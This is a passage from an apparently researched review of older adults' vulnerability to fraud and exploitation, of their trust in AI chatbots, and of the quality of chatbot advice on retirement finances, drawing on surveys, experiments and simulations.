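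The gene finding is much less certain than the finding on age. Only 46 people carried the variant and their average age was 42, so the result for older carriers depends on very few people. It was barely statistically significant in both tests (*p* = 0.036 and 0.042). A replication with several hundred older carriers would settle whether the result is real.

Everyone over 55 in the study had passed a test for normal cognition, so it provides no direct evidence about people with impairment. Sergeyev and colleagues included such people in their study of practical judgment. They asked a relative or friend of each participant whether the participant had fallen for a scam, or come close, since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants with worse judgment, as measured by the judgment test or by the relative or friend's ratings, were more likely to have done so.

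### Loneliness, depression and secrecy

Depression and unmet social needs may matter as much as cognition. Lichtenberg, Stickney and Paulson (2013) also used the Health and Retirement Study in *Is Psychological Vulnerability Related to the Experience of Fraud in Older Adults?* Among people with both the most depressive symptoms and the least satisfying social lives, 14% reported fraud, compared with 4.1% of everyone else.

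That is a large difference, but losing money to a criminal can itself make someone depressed and withdrawn. Leguizamon and colleagues cite a later study that measured depressive symptoms first, and the symptoms still predicted fraud over the next four years. In that study, people with more education were also at higher risk, perhaps because they had more money to lose.

Having close relationships seems to matter more for older adults' financial vulnerability than having many. In *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Age*, Han (2024) studied 115 older adults without significant cognitive impairment. Those with deeper relationships had lower vulnerability scores, judging by the negative estimate, while the size of their social circle made no detectable difference. The study measured how vulnerable people felt, not whether they lost money. The result is still plausible, because someone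 with many acquaintances may have nobody she would show an embarrassing message to.

Criminals also isolate their victims. In the scams with the largest losses, they often warn victims not to tell friends or family and coach them on what to say to bank staff, according to Money Talks News. Novak describes a Michigan woman in her 70s who lost $175,000 to someone posing as the actor Johnny Depp. The criminals told her to keep the payments secret from her family. Even close relatives who speak to a victim every day may therefore not know about the fraud.

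### Is the risk highest in early decline?

Sergeyev and colleagues suggest that the risk of fraud may rise and then fall as cognition gets worse. Healthy older people can usually judge an offer well. People with advanced dementia judge badly, but they may no longer answer the phone, use email or control a bank account. The people at greatest risk would then be those in between, whose judgment has begun to slip but who still manage alone.

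This middle group would include people with mild cognitive impairment, people with subjective cognitive decline (who notice that their thinking has got worse but still score normally on tests), and presumably some people with mild dementia.

People with mild cognitive impairment are at higher risk, but Sergeyev and colleagues cite evidence that people with severe impairment may be at lower risk. This idea is plausible but tentative. Their own study included nobody with dementia, so it couldn't test whether the risk falls again. Even if it does, the lower risk would apply mainly to fraud by strangers, because a relative or carer who takes over a person's money has the opportunity to steal it.

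### Poor scam awareness as an early sign of dementia

Falling for scams might be one of the first effects of Alzheimer's disease, like the missed credit card payments that can start six years before a diagnosis. *Scam Awareness Related to Incident Alzheimer Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Boyle et al., 2019) tested this idea on 935 older people in the Chicago area who didn't have dementia. Participants filled in a short questionnaire on habits and beliefs, such as whether they answered calls from unknown numbers and whether they found it hard to end a call with a telemarketer.

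Over about six years, 151 participants developed Alzheimer's dementia. Each one-point increase in susceptibility was associated with a 56% higher rate of Alzheimer's dementia (95% confidence interval 21% to 101%) and a 47% higher rate of mild cognitive impairment. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for cognitive test scores, so the questionnaire seems to have measured something those tests missed.

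Still, a poor score is only weak evidence about any one person. About 16% of the whole group developed Alzheimer's dementia, so someone a point above average would most likely not develop it in those six years. Some people also stay on the line with telemarketers because they are polite or lonely.

Brain scans offer a possible explanation. The entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory, is among the first places that Alzheimer's disease damages. Han measured its thickness in 97 older adults without significant cognitive impairment, and those with a thinner entorhinal cortex scored higher for financial vulnerability. The association held after adjustment for cognition, but each person was scanned only once, so the study can't show that thinning comes before the vulnerability.

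### Relatives and carers

Most of these figures leave out theft by people the victim knows. The FBI has no category for a son who uses his mother's debit card, and she might not call it fraud in a survey. Leguizamon and colleagues cite estimates that 5% to 17% of people aged 60 and over are financially exploited each year. The range is wide partly because researchers disagree about what to count.

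Older people can lose more money to someone they know than to a stranger. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019), analysed reports that banks and other firms had filed with the government. The average loss was about $50,000 when the older person knew the suspect and $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger. These averages cover only cases that firms noticed and reported.

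Relatives and carers can get at an older person's money more easily than a stranger can. They may know the bank password, collect the post, or hold a power of attorney, a legal document that lets them act for the older person. They can also take small amounts for years, and no single withdrawal would look strange to a bank. A nephew who withdraws an extra $200 a week for himself takes $10,400 a year, more than eleven times the median loss that older people report to the FTC.

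Impairment makes theft by a helper easier because a person who needs help with money usually can't check the helper's work. The victim may also have good reason not to report it. If her carer is the only person who can get her out of bed, reporting him could mean moving to a nursing home.

A close relative is often the person best placed to notice fraud but is sometimes the one committing it, which complicates the usual advice to involve the family. Studies that ask relatives whether an older person has been exploited can also miss cases, because a relative who is stealing has a strong reason to say no.

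### What AI adds for fraudsters

In 2025 the FBI began to label complaints that mention AI. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of these and lost $352 million, an average of about $112,000 per complaint. They filed 14% of the AI-related complaints from all ages but suffered 39% of the losses.

The high average doesn't show that AI makes fraud more damaging, because investment fraud accounts for about 70% of AI-related losses across all ages and causes large losses with or without AI. The label may also cover some schemes that only advertised an "AI trading system". The $352 million is under 5% of older people's reported losses, but the real share could be far higher, since the FBI notes that many victims don't realise criminals used AI on them.

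A long investment or romance fraud takes weeks of friendly conversation, and criminal groups in Southeast Asia force trafficked people to do much of that work. A language model can hold these conversations more cheaply. Criminals can also use AI to make videos in which a celebrity or company director appears to endorse a fund.

Among AI-related complaints, the FBI recorded $632 million of losses to investment fraud and just over $5 million to distress scams, such as "grandparent" calls in which a cloned voice sounds like a relative in trouble. Voice cloning receives a lot of attention, especially in these calls, but a family can usually send much less money in an afternoon than someone will invest over three months.

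In a 2025 test by the news agency Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding, phishing emails written by AI deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers.

AI also removes some of the clues people have learned to look for, such as bad spelling or a reply that doesn't fit the question. The clues that remain often depend on memory. When her friend says in May that he is divorced, the woman of 78 can notice the contradiction only if she remembers him saying in March that he was a widower. Better-written fraud could therefore harm people with memory problems more than others, though nobody appears to have tested this.

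## Do older adults trust chatbots, and who follows their advice most?

Older adults use chatbots less than younger adults do, and say they trust them less. But a person's general trust in AI may be a poor predictor of whether a chatbot's argument will change their mind. In the most relevant experiment, people changed their minds more often when they found the decision hard or doubted their first answer. In one of its two tests, people with lower cognitive scores also changed their minds more often.

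### How many older people ask AI about money

In February 2026, 23% of Americans aged 65 and over said they used chatbots at all and 7% said they used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). Among adults under 50, 63% used chatbots and a third did so daily. The share of those 65 and over who use chatbots has roughly doubled from 12% in 2024, although Pew changed the wording of its question in between.

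Older people also come across AI answers without opening a chatbot. In the same survey, 38% of over-65s said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 14% weren't sure whether they did. Someone who searches for an investment fund may therefore act on an AI's answer but tell a pollster that she has never used a chatbot.

In spring 2026, Gallup and the financial firm Edward Jones polled 5,075 American adults about financial guidance. Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that three quarters had sought guidance in the past year, and 18% of that group, or about 14% of all adults, had used an AI tool. About three in ten adults had at least some confidence in AI's financial expertise, and only 3% had a great deal.

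| Generation | Guidance-seekers who used AI | Guidance-seekers who used a professional adviser | All adults with at least some confidence in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | about 25% | 14% | 32% |
| Millennials | about 25% | 21% | 36% |
| Gen X | 16% | 34% | 27% |
| Baby boomers | 7% | 55% | 15% |

Baby boomers were between 61 and 80 at the time. Seventy percent of them had sought guidance, and 7% of that group used AI, which is about one in twenty boomers overall.

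Other polls give much higher figures. In a survey by the bank TD, 30% of boomers said they used AI to make financial decisions, according to American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*. "Making financial decisions" may cover more than seeking guidance, which could explain part of the gap. Gallup's figure deserves more weight because its sample came from a panel designed to represent the whole population (Morga, 2026, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*). TD also has a commercial interest in the subject of its poll.

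### What people say about trust

The most detailed figures by age are in *AI Consumer Research*, from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). For a review of AI in consumer finance, the FCA commissioned a survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts in April 2026.

| Age | Trust AI tools completely or a lot to be accurate | Consider their financial information reliable | Would use AI that recommends | Would use AI that acts alone within set goals |
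|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 29% | 30% | 49% | 27% |
| 25–34 | 29% | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| 35–44 | 27% | 35% | 46% | 28% |
| 45–54 | 20% | 29% | 36% | 22% |
| 55–64 | 15% | 21% | 29% | 14% |
| 65–74 | 7% | 13% | 21% | 9% |
| 75 and over | 4% | 12% | 17% | 7% |

Strong trust in AI falls much faster with age than willingness to use it. Among people aged 75 and over, only one in 25 trusts AI strongly, but one in six would let it review their finances and recommend what to do. Some of these people presumably trust AI a little and think that is enough for a suggestion they can turn down.

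The age gap in trust may come more from unfamiliarity than from age itself. *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI*, a 2025 survey by the University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging, found that among 2,883 Americans aged 50 to 97, 70% of those who had used AI had at least some trust in its information, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to try it. If use builds trust, older people's caution could fade quickly as more of them start using chatbots.

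Many older people distrust AI, but most are interested in using it to help with money. AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026) found that 39% of Americans aged 50 and over didn't trust AI to give accurate information or perform tasks reliably, but 66% were interested in using it for fraud detection and financial planning. AARP's *AI & Health 50-Plus Consumer Pulse Series* also found that two in five of the over-50s who had used AI had asked it a health question, though trust was much lower than use.

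Half of the Michigan sample felt confident that they could tell when AI information was wrong, but only 6% felt very confident. AI users were more confident than non-users (57% to 41%). The poll didn't test whether respondents could actually spot errors.

The British survey also asked people what they had done with AI's advice when choosing a financial product. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% said they had compared the advice with other sources, and 14% to 25% said they had followed it. These answers may overstate how carefully people checked, because people may remember checking more than they did, and the "other source" could have been an AI summary in a search engine. The published results for this question aren't split by age.

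Some people trust AI over human experts. Citizens Advice, a British charity that gives free advice on debt and other problems, responded to the FCA's review with evidence from its own advisers. Its response, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, reports that more and more consumers trust language models for financial advice, and that advisers have trouble with clients who don't believe the advice they get from the charity. It gives no figure for how many of these clients are older.

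People in financial difficulty may be more open to AI. In the British survey, 46% of those the researchers classed as financially vulnerable would use an AI that makes recommendations, compared with 36% of all respondents. Older people were less willing, and the results don't show whether age or vulnerability matters more for people who are both old and vulnerable.

### Whom the surveys miss

None of these surveys reports its results by cognitive state, so they provide no direct evidence about people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia.

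Such people are probably scarce in the samples too. To take part in the British survey, people had to join an online panel, respond to an invitation within about a week, and answer many questions, some about imaginary products. The FCA's *The Mills Review* lists quotas for age, internet ability and other characteristics, but none for memory or thinking, so a quota for over-75s can be filled entirely by people who find online forms easy.

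The Michigan researchers also interviewed people by phone, which helps to reach those who are offline, but only 32% of the people they invited completed the survey. Smaller studies can collect more detail from each person. For *AI and Independence* (2026), by AgeTech Collaborative from AARP, 19 people aged 50 and over kept a three-day diary about AI, and researchers then interviewed 12 people in depth. But the diary was also online, and 19 people are too few to show how common any attitude or behavior is.

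The missing people probably use chatbots less than the people who answered, so the surveys may overstate how many older people use AI. It's harder to say whether impaired people who do use chatbots trust them more or less than other users do. The closest evidence comes from the Michigan sample, where people with fair or poor physical or mental health were less likely to trust AI information, but poor health isn't the same as cognitive impairment.

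### Changing older people's minds about a moral dilemma

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance directly in 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Each person judged two versions of the trolley problem, a moral puzzle in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch diverts the trolley to another track, where it kills one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path.

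On the first day, the participants took a standard intelligence test. On the second, they rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person to save five on a scale from 1 to 6, and rated their confidence and the difficulty of the judgment from 1 to 5. The experimenter then reminded them of their answer and showed them a video of ChatGPT writing the opposite case. GPT-4o generated the arguments, each of which contained reasons from five perspectives and no emotional appeals. Participants read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again. Tamura and colleagues counted a reversal when someone moved from "appropriate" to "inappropriate" or vice versa.

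About a third of participants reversed their judgment (32% in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma). The table shows the reversal rates by age, followed by odds ratios from a single model that includes all the listed factors along with distrust of AI and previous use of language models. An odds ratio above 1 means reversal was more likely, and a 95% confidence interval that includes 1 means the effect could be due to chance.

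| | Switch dilemma | Footbridge dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults who reversed | 23% | 32% |
| Older adults who reversed | 39% | 41% |
| Odds ratio, older compared with younger | 4.62 (1.38–15.47) | 1.23 (0.38–3.95) |
| Odds ratio per extra IQ point | 0.99 (0.95–1.02) | 0.94 (0.91–0.98) |
| Odds ratio per extra point of confidence | 0.57 (0.41–0.81) | 0.74 (0.54–1.01) |
| Odds ratio per extra point of difficulty | 1.44 (1.01–2.04) | 1.41 (1.04–1.92) |
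| Odds ratio per extra point of trust in AI | 1.07 (0.96–1.19) | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) |

The evidence that older people reverse more often is weaker than the adjusted odds ratio of 4.62 suggests. Across both dilemmas, the age difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). In the switch dilemma, the raw percentages give an odds ratio of only about 2.1. The adjusted ratio is probably larger partly because older adults were more confident in their first answers (3.7 out of 5, compared with 2.9), and confident people reversed less. Older adults reversed more often than equally confident younger ones. They did move significantly further along the six-point scale in the switch dilemma, though not in the footbridge dilemma.

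Age is also hard to separate from unfamiliarity with the technology. Only 9 of the 74 older adults had ever used a language model, compared with 47 of the 56 students. Some of the older adults may have been impressed by the technology because it was new to them. If the study were repeated today, more of the older adults would probably have used chatbots, and the age gap might be different.

In the footbridge dilemma, each additional IQ point lowered the odds of reversal by about 6%, so a person who scored 15 points lower than another had about 2.5 times the odds of reversing. Older adults who reversed did significantly worse on nine of the ten parts of the intelligence test than those who didn't. The students showed no such pattern, and neither did older adults in the switch dilemma. Tamura and colleagues had expected lower cognitive scores to go with more reversals among older people, but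 they didn't register their predictions in advance and found the link in only one of two dilemmas, so the result still needs to be replicated.

General trust in AI did not predict whether people reversed their decisions in either dilemma. The questionnaire asked people how much they agreed with statements such as "AI generally produces correct results", and older and younger adults gave similar answers. Trust may still matter. Trust scores typically differed from the average by about four points, and in the switch dilemma the confidence interval for the effect of a four-point difference runs from 15% lower odds of reversal to double the odds. These results do rule out trust as the overwhelming influence.

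The findings on confidence and difficulty are more consistent, but part of the effect may come from how reversals are counted. People who feel unsure probably choose answers near the middle of the scale, such as "somewhat appropriate", and they need to move only one step to count as having reversed.

The study also had no comparison group. No participants read the same arguments from a human adviser, so the result might reflect the effect of good arguments in general and not of AI. No participants judged the dilemmas a second time without reading an argument either, and some people might have changed their answers anyway.

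These findings may not apply to decisions about savings. No participant reported a history of dementia, and the older group had an average IQ of 116 for their age, well above the norm of 100. If lower cognitive ability does make people easier to sway, people with impairment might change their minds much more often, but that is an inference. Participants also watched a recording and couldn't reply to it. A real conversation might persuade them more, since the chatbot could answer their objections. The dilemmas also have no correct answer, so we can't tell whether the people who changed their minds were gullible or sensible.

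### Choosing songs with and without AI

The same five researchers had already published a more hopeful result in *Preference-Aligned Options from Generative AI Compensates for Age-Related Cognitive Decline* (Ishibashi, Tamura and colleagues, 2025). They asked 56 younger and 74 older adults to choose a song for a road trip and another for a journey into space. The trolley study had groups of the same sizes, so the same people may have taken part in both. If so, the two papers are not independent evidence.

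In one condition, participants thought of songs from memory and picked one. In the other, they ticked their favourite genres, eras, moods and tempos on a checklist, and GPT-4o suggested five matching songs. They then rated how hard the choice was and how satisfied they were with it.

AI made choosing feel easier for both age groups, especially for the unfamiliar space journey, but it didn't make either group more satisfied. Without AI, older adults with lower IQ scores tended to find the road-trip choice harder (a correlation of −0.29), but this correlation nearly disappeared with AI (−0.06). For the space journey, the correlation between IQ and satisfaction fell from 0.29 without AI to 0.09 with it.

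"Compensates" is a strong word for this result. The AI made the choice easier for younger adults more than for older ones, so the age gap in difficulty widened. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that comparing five songs was demanding for older people, who tend to prefer fewer options. With only 74 older adults, correlations of −0.29 and −0.06 aren't reliably different. In the space task, people with better verbal ability still tended to find the choice easier when they had AI.

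The task also leaves out most of what makes financial advice risky. Picking a dull song for a road trip has no lasting consequences, unlike picking the wrong annuity, which a person may live with for 20 years. Ishibashi and colleagues measured how the choice felt rather than how good it was, so an assistant could score well by making a bad investment feel easy to choose.

Still, the experiment is useful because it separates thinking of the options from choosing among them. Memory loss makes it harder to think of the options, but someone who can't remember which savings accounts exist may still know that she wants to be able to withdraw her money at any time.

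### Do people take more advice as they get older?

*Age, anger and gratitude*, an online experiment on how much weight people give to human advice, found no evidence that people take more or less advice as they get older. Older participants were less confident both before and after they saw the advice.

This result makes a large effect of age alone less likely, but it provides little evidence about how older adults respond to bad advice. According to *Older adults' decision-making following bad advice* (Leon, 2024), earlier research on older people's advice-taking gave participants no feedback from which to learn how good the advice was. In everyday life, people eventually find out, and they can stop asking someone whose recommendations turn out badly. But feedback on financial decisions can take years to arrive, so the laboratory tasks may resemble retirement planning quite well in this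 respect.

In *What Factors are Associated with Age Differences In Intentional Decision Avoidance?* (2025), older participants were more likely than younger ones to avoid making a choice, and more likely to feel better after avoiding one. People avoided choices more when the choices felt mentally demanding, but that didn't explain the age difference. An assistant that offers to decide for them could be very attractive to people who find it a relief to avoid a decision.

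General research on chatbots suggests that people of any age have trouble ignoring bad answers. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared people who looked things up with a language model to people who used an ordinary search engine. The two groups decided about equally well when the model was right, but its users relied on it too much when it was wrong.

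In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) had 285 American adults rate advice on fictional people's money decisions. Trust in the advice was the strongest predictor of whether participants would feel comfortable following it. This seems to contradict Tamura and colleagues' finding that trust doesn't matter, but Tamura and colleagues asked about trust in AI in general, and someone who distrusts chatbots can still find a particular answer convincing.

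The two questions Kapadia and colleagues asked are also very similar. Someone who says she would trust the advice in that situation will nearly always say she would be comfortable following it, and neither answer has consequences for her. The participants were 40 years old on average and none was over 70, so the study provides little evidence about older adults.

No published experiment appears to have recorded what older people did with their own money after they were given a finance chatbot or an AI scam checker. Tamura and colleagues knew of no earlier study that measured people's cognitive function and tested whether decline affects how they respond to a language model. Any claim about people with dementia following a chatbot's financial advice is therefore extrapolated from people without dementia.

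### Useful offloading or greater susceptibility?

Tamura and colleagues offer two explanations for why people with lower cognitive scores gave way more often. They may have used the AI's argument to help them think (cognitive offloading). Or they may have been more susceptible to persuasion because they found it hard to defend their own view against a fluent argument for the opposite one.

Offloading is the more hopeful reading. Bailey, Ebner and colleagues point out in *The weight of advice in older age* that taking advice may be especially valuable for older adults whose own decisions have got worse. The retired shop manager choosing between two annuities is offloading if he asks the assistant when each one will have paid out more in total, then applies the answer to his own goals. He should follow the assistant closely on arithmetic but not on whether he cares more about income now or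 at 90. If the assistant recommended the level annuity as "better for men like you", he would ask why.

If he is susceptible, he will yield on both. He might want the rising annuity at first because of what inflation did to his mother's pension, then read five tidy reasons for the level one and change his mind without being able to answer any of them. He might change it back when a salesperson gives him five reasons for the rising one. Because anyone can persuade him easily, the last argument he hears could decide where his money goes.

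Being easily persuaded could even help the 78-year-old woman with $180,000 in savings, though only briefly. If a chatbot argued firmly that her gardening friend's fund looked like a scam, she might agree and leave her money where it was. But the friend writes every day, so he would answer the chatbot's argument by that evening, and she might then believe him instead.

The readings differ most clearly in what happens when advice is bad. Suppose the advice is good with probability *p*. A person who fully follows good advice gains *G*, and one who fully follows bad advice loses *L*. If the person gives a weight of *a* to good advice and *b* to bad advice, then roughly:

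expected gain per decision = *p* × *a* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *b* × *L*

Suppose the chatbot is right nine times in ten, good advice is worth $500, and bad advice costs $6,000. A person who gives every answer a weight of 0.8 gains an average of $360 per decision from good advice and loses $480 from bad advice, for a net loss of $120. Someone who gives good advice the same weight, but notices enough of the bad advice to give it a weight of only 0.3, loses $180 from bad advice and has a net gain of $180.

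These figures are invented, but they show why it isn't enough to know how strongly someone follows advice. The two people in the example rely equally on good answers but differ in whether they rely less on bad ones. Neither Kobe experiment could measure that difference, because neither included wrong answers.

Most likely, people with mild impairment begin by handing tasks to a chatbot and gradually lose the ability to check the results. They would be unable to tell from the experience when this had happened, because asking a chatbot for a total feels the same whether or not they could spot an error in it.

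Cognitive impairment could lead people to rely on chatbots too much or too little, depending on whether they are aware of it. In the trolley study, people who doubted their first answer were easier to sway, so an impaired person who knows that she struggles with money might accept almost anything a chatbot suggests. But Mazzonna and Peracchi found that many people don't notice their own decline. These people may still feel sure of themselves, and might resist a chatbot's warning about a bad investment more firmly than a healthy person who is a little unsure.

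A more accurate chatbot would most help people who can't tell good advice from bad, provided they ask it before they act. If the chatbot in the example were right 99 times in 100, the person who gives every answer a weight of 0.8 would gain about $350 per decision instead of losing $120.

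## How good is chatbot advice on retirement and later-life money?

Chatbots give sound general advice on saving and investing, but they tend to tell retired people to spend less than they can afford. There is much less evidence on how well they handle the detailed rules that affect older people, such as those on Medicare and paying for care.

### A simulated lifetime of following ChatGPT

For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), the most thorough test so far, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write to a chatbot about their money. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their savings between shares and safer options. The 952 usable sets of messages averaged 97 words, and only about a third of the descriptions mentioned a dollar amount.

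The researchers then simulated people who did whatever GPT-5.2, the latest ChatGPT model at the time, told them to do every year from age 22 to 89. Each simulated year had four steps:

1. The program picked messages from a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in them with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer, with no memory of earlier years.
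3. A second, smaller model turned the answer into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of investment.
4. The simulation drew random changes in pay, employment and markets, which set the person's finances for the next year.

Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with respondents' own financial decisions and with a life-cycle model. This model is a standard economic calculation of how someone should spread spending over a lifetime when pay, investment returns and length of life are uncertain.

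The advice improved on what people were doing. A third of respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had under $10,000. In the simulation, nearly everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30, and nearly everyone came to own shares, mostly through diversified funds. The proportion of savings in shares fell after about age 45, which fits the usual advice to take less investment risk as retirement nears.

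These gains depend on following the advice perfectly for decades, so they are a poor guide for someone who first consults a chatbot at 72. In a comparison more relevant to that person, applying one round of advice to respondents' real finances raised share ownership by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

Only 132 of the respondents were retired, 8% were in their 70s, and virtually nobody was 80 or over. The simulated 85-year-old's question was therefore a younger retiree's message with the numbers changed. The study also didn't measure anyone's cognition. A person with memory problems might forget to mention a pension or give the wrong balance, and nobody has tested how such mistakes affect the advice.

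### Spending too little in retirement

More than 98% of the retirement withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended were 4% or less of the person's savings. In the life-cycle model, almost nobody withdrew that little.

The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes an experiment in which seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all recommended a 4% withdrawal rate to every hypothetical person. The figure comes from the "4% rule", which human advisers also use. Under the usual version of the rule, a retiree spends 4% of her savings in the first year and then raises the amount with inflation.

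Suppose a retired teacher aged 70 has $300,000. The 4% rule gives her $12,000 a year on top of her Social Security. If she instead spends her savings evenly over 25 years, and they earn 2% a year above inflation, she can spend:

yearly spending = 300,000 × 0.02 ÷ (1 − 1.02⁻²⁵) ≈ $15,400

| | 4% rule | Even spending over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending, in today's money | $12,000 | $15,400 |
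| Savings left at 85 | $196,000 | $138,000 |
| Age when the money runs out | 105 | 95 |
| Age when it runs out if savings fall by 20% at the start | about 96 | about 89 |

The extra $3,400 a year could pay for taxis when she stops driving, or for trips to see her grandchildren while she is well enough to travel. But if she spends it, she has less protection if she lives a long time or the market falls early.

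Neither calculation includes the cost of care. If she needed a care home at 85 and paid $100,000 a year for it from her savings, the money left under the 4% rule would last about two years, and the money left under even spending would last less than 17 months.

She could also buy an annuity. At the second rate quoted to the retired shop manager, $300,000 would buy a lifelong income that starts at $18,000 a year and rises by 3% annually. It can pay more than either plan because the insurer keeps the money of people who die early. But she couldn't get the $300,000 back to pay for care, and she might leave nothing to her family. The simulation's four kinds of investment didn't include annuities, so the study doesn't test whether a chatbot would advise her well about one.

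The life-cycle model probably overstates how much retirees underspend. In the model, everyone dies by 90, and nobody faces a care bill or wants to leave an inheritance. It also uses an average share return of about 8.4% a year above inflation, based on American returns between 1925 and 2006. A cautious retiree who withdraws 4% may be allowing for things the model leaves out.

Giving people of very different ages the same withdrawal percentage is harder to defend. An 88-year-old with $300,000 who planned for ten more years could spend about $33,400 a year under the formula above, compared with $12,000 under the 4% rule.

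The advice in the simulation also followed other rules of thumb. Before retirement, 31% of recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. When simulated workers lost their jobs and about half their income, the advice led them to cut spending by about half too, even if they had plenty saved. An older person might get equally poor advice after losing a husband's pension, though the study didn't test this.

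GPT-5.2 also rarely told people to rebalance, which means restoring the original mix of investments by selling some of whatever has grown. If the teacher has half her money in shares at 70 and the shares double by the time she is 80, she will have two thirds of it in shares and be taking more risk than she chose. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra had much the same faults.

### How the question changes the advice

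People who knew less about finance got advice that would leave them with less money. Choukhmane and colleagues gave respondents a five-question test of financial literacy, then ran separate simulations using messages from those who got every question right and those who made at least one mistake. The second group's messages led to $46,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended holding fewer shares.

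Messages from people who hadn't used AI for financial advice before led to about $100,000 less wealth, because the model told them to save less. These gaps are measured before retirement, and the study gives no equivalent figure for retirees. But financial literacy falls with age and few older people have used chatbots, so older users may be at a disadvantage for both reasons.

Women's messages led to about $60,000 less than men's. To find out why, the researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's sex and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. About two thirds of the difference in recommended holdings of diversified share funds came from what men and women wrote, and the other third came from the label alone. The model may have treated being a woman as a sign of wanting less risk, which is less reliable than a direct question about risk.

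A structured prompt fixed some of these problems. The researchers' prompt listed the person's finances, set out assumptions about tax and investment returns, and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in life-cycle planning. With this prompt, people spent more of their savings in retirement and cut back less after losing a job, but they still didn't rebalance. Choukhmane told Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, that regular people don't write their prompts the way a finance professor does.

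Assistants that can read a user's accounts could fill in missing balances, but that may not change the advice much. In another test, the researchers added full financial details to respondents' own messages and asked GPT-5.2 for exact figures. The share of withdrawals at or below 4% fell only from 98.3% to 92.4%. The instructions and assumptions in the structured prompt therefore seem to account for most of that prompt's effect. A provider could build similar instructions into its assistant so that an older user wouldn't have to know what to ask.

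Even the same question can get quite different answers. When the researchers ran each respondent's messages through the whole process five times, the recommended yearly spending typically varied by about $3,200 (the median standard deviation), nearly as much as the gap between the teacher's two spending plans.

### When one detail decides the portfolio

A chatbot may mention every fact in a person's message but base its recommendation on only one. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, call this heuristic collapse. They invented 1,000 investors with different ages, incomes, savings, time horizons and attitudes to risk, and asked four OpenAI models to build each investor a portfolio from the same 20 products. They then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict the portfolios from the investors' details, and measured how much each detail contributed.

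Their measure of concentration adds up the squares of those contributions:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

If five details each contribute 20%, the score is 0.2. If one contributes 80% and the other four 5% each, it is 0.65. A score of 1 would mean that a single detail explained everything.

GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.78 for its recommendations on shares. In most of the models, investors' stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and time horizon mattered much less, and income hardly mattered. The full version of GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly, so this imbalance may shrink as models improve.

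Suppose a 40-year-old with a good salary and a 78-year-old who will need her savings in two years both call themselves adventurous. A model that relies mainly on that description could give them similar portfolios, but only the 40-year-old would have time to recover from a market crash. Attitude to risk should still matter a lot, and Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for anyone.

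An older person's description of her own attitude to risk may also be unreliable. People's confidence in their financial decisions stays steady while their knowledge declines, and someone who has just heard about a friend's profits may feel unusually bold. This is an inference, because Ross and Lo used invented investors and didn't study cognitive decline.

Web search only partly helped. It made GPT-4o's recommendations 65% less concentrated for cash and savings, but 16% more concentrated for shares. With search, the GPT-5.4 models also gave different investors more similar portfolios, perhaps because they kept finding the same popular products.

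### Scores on finance tests

OpenAI published scores from its own personal finance benchmark when it launched account linking in May 2026. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the feature's default model, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. The score combines accuracy with experts' ratings of answer quality. More than 50 finance professionals helped OpenAI develop the criteria and graded the answers.

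A score of 79 combines two measures, so it doesn't mean that 79% of the answers were right. OpenAI built the benchmark, ran the test and published the result to promote its product. It gave no score for human advisers on the same tasks and no separate results for retirement questions. The benchmark is better evidence that OpenAI's models are improving than that any of them is good enough for a retiree to rely on.

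*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports results on retirement separately. It compared closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with open models, which anyone can download.

| Topic | Six closed models | Six open models |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement planning and pension income | 65–100% | 30–55% |
| Personal income tax planning | 40–100% | 10–30% |

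Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were the most consistently strong models, often with near-perfect scores on topics including retirement. Scores on these two topics all differ by multiples of five points, which suggests that each had only about 20 questions, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between closed and open models is too large to dismiss for that reason. An older person may not know which kind of model a budgeting app uses, and its wrong answers could sound as confident as correct ones.

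### Medicare, Social Security and the cost of care

Many later-life decisions depend on rules that change every year or differ from place to place. Americans on Medicare, for example, can choose between the traditional public scheme and Medicare Advantage plans from private insurers, which often limit which doctors a patient can see. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *In Pittsburgh, Medicare Advantage shopping can be a trial* (2026) calls choosing such a plan a job "tailor-made for artificial intelligence".

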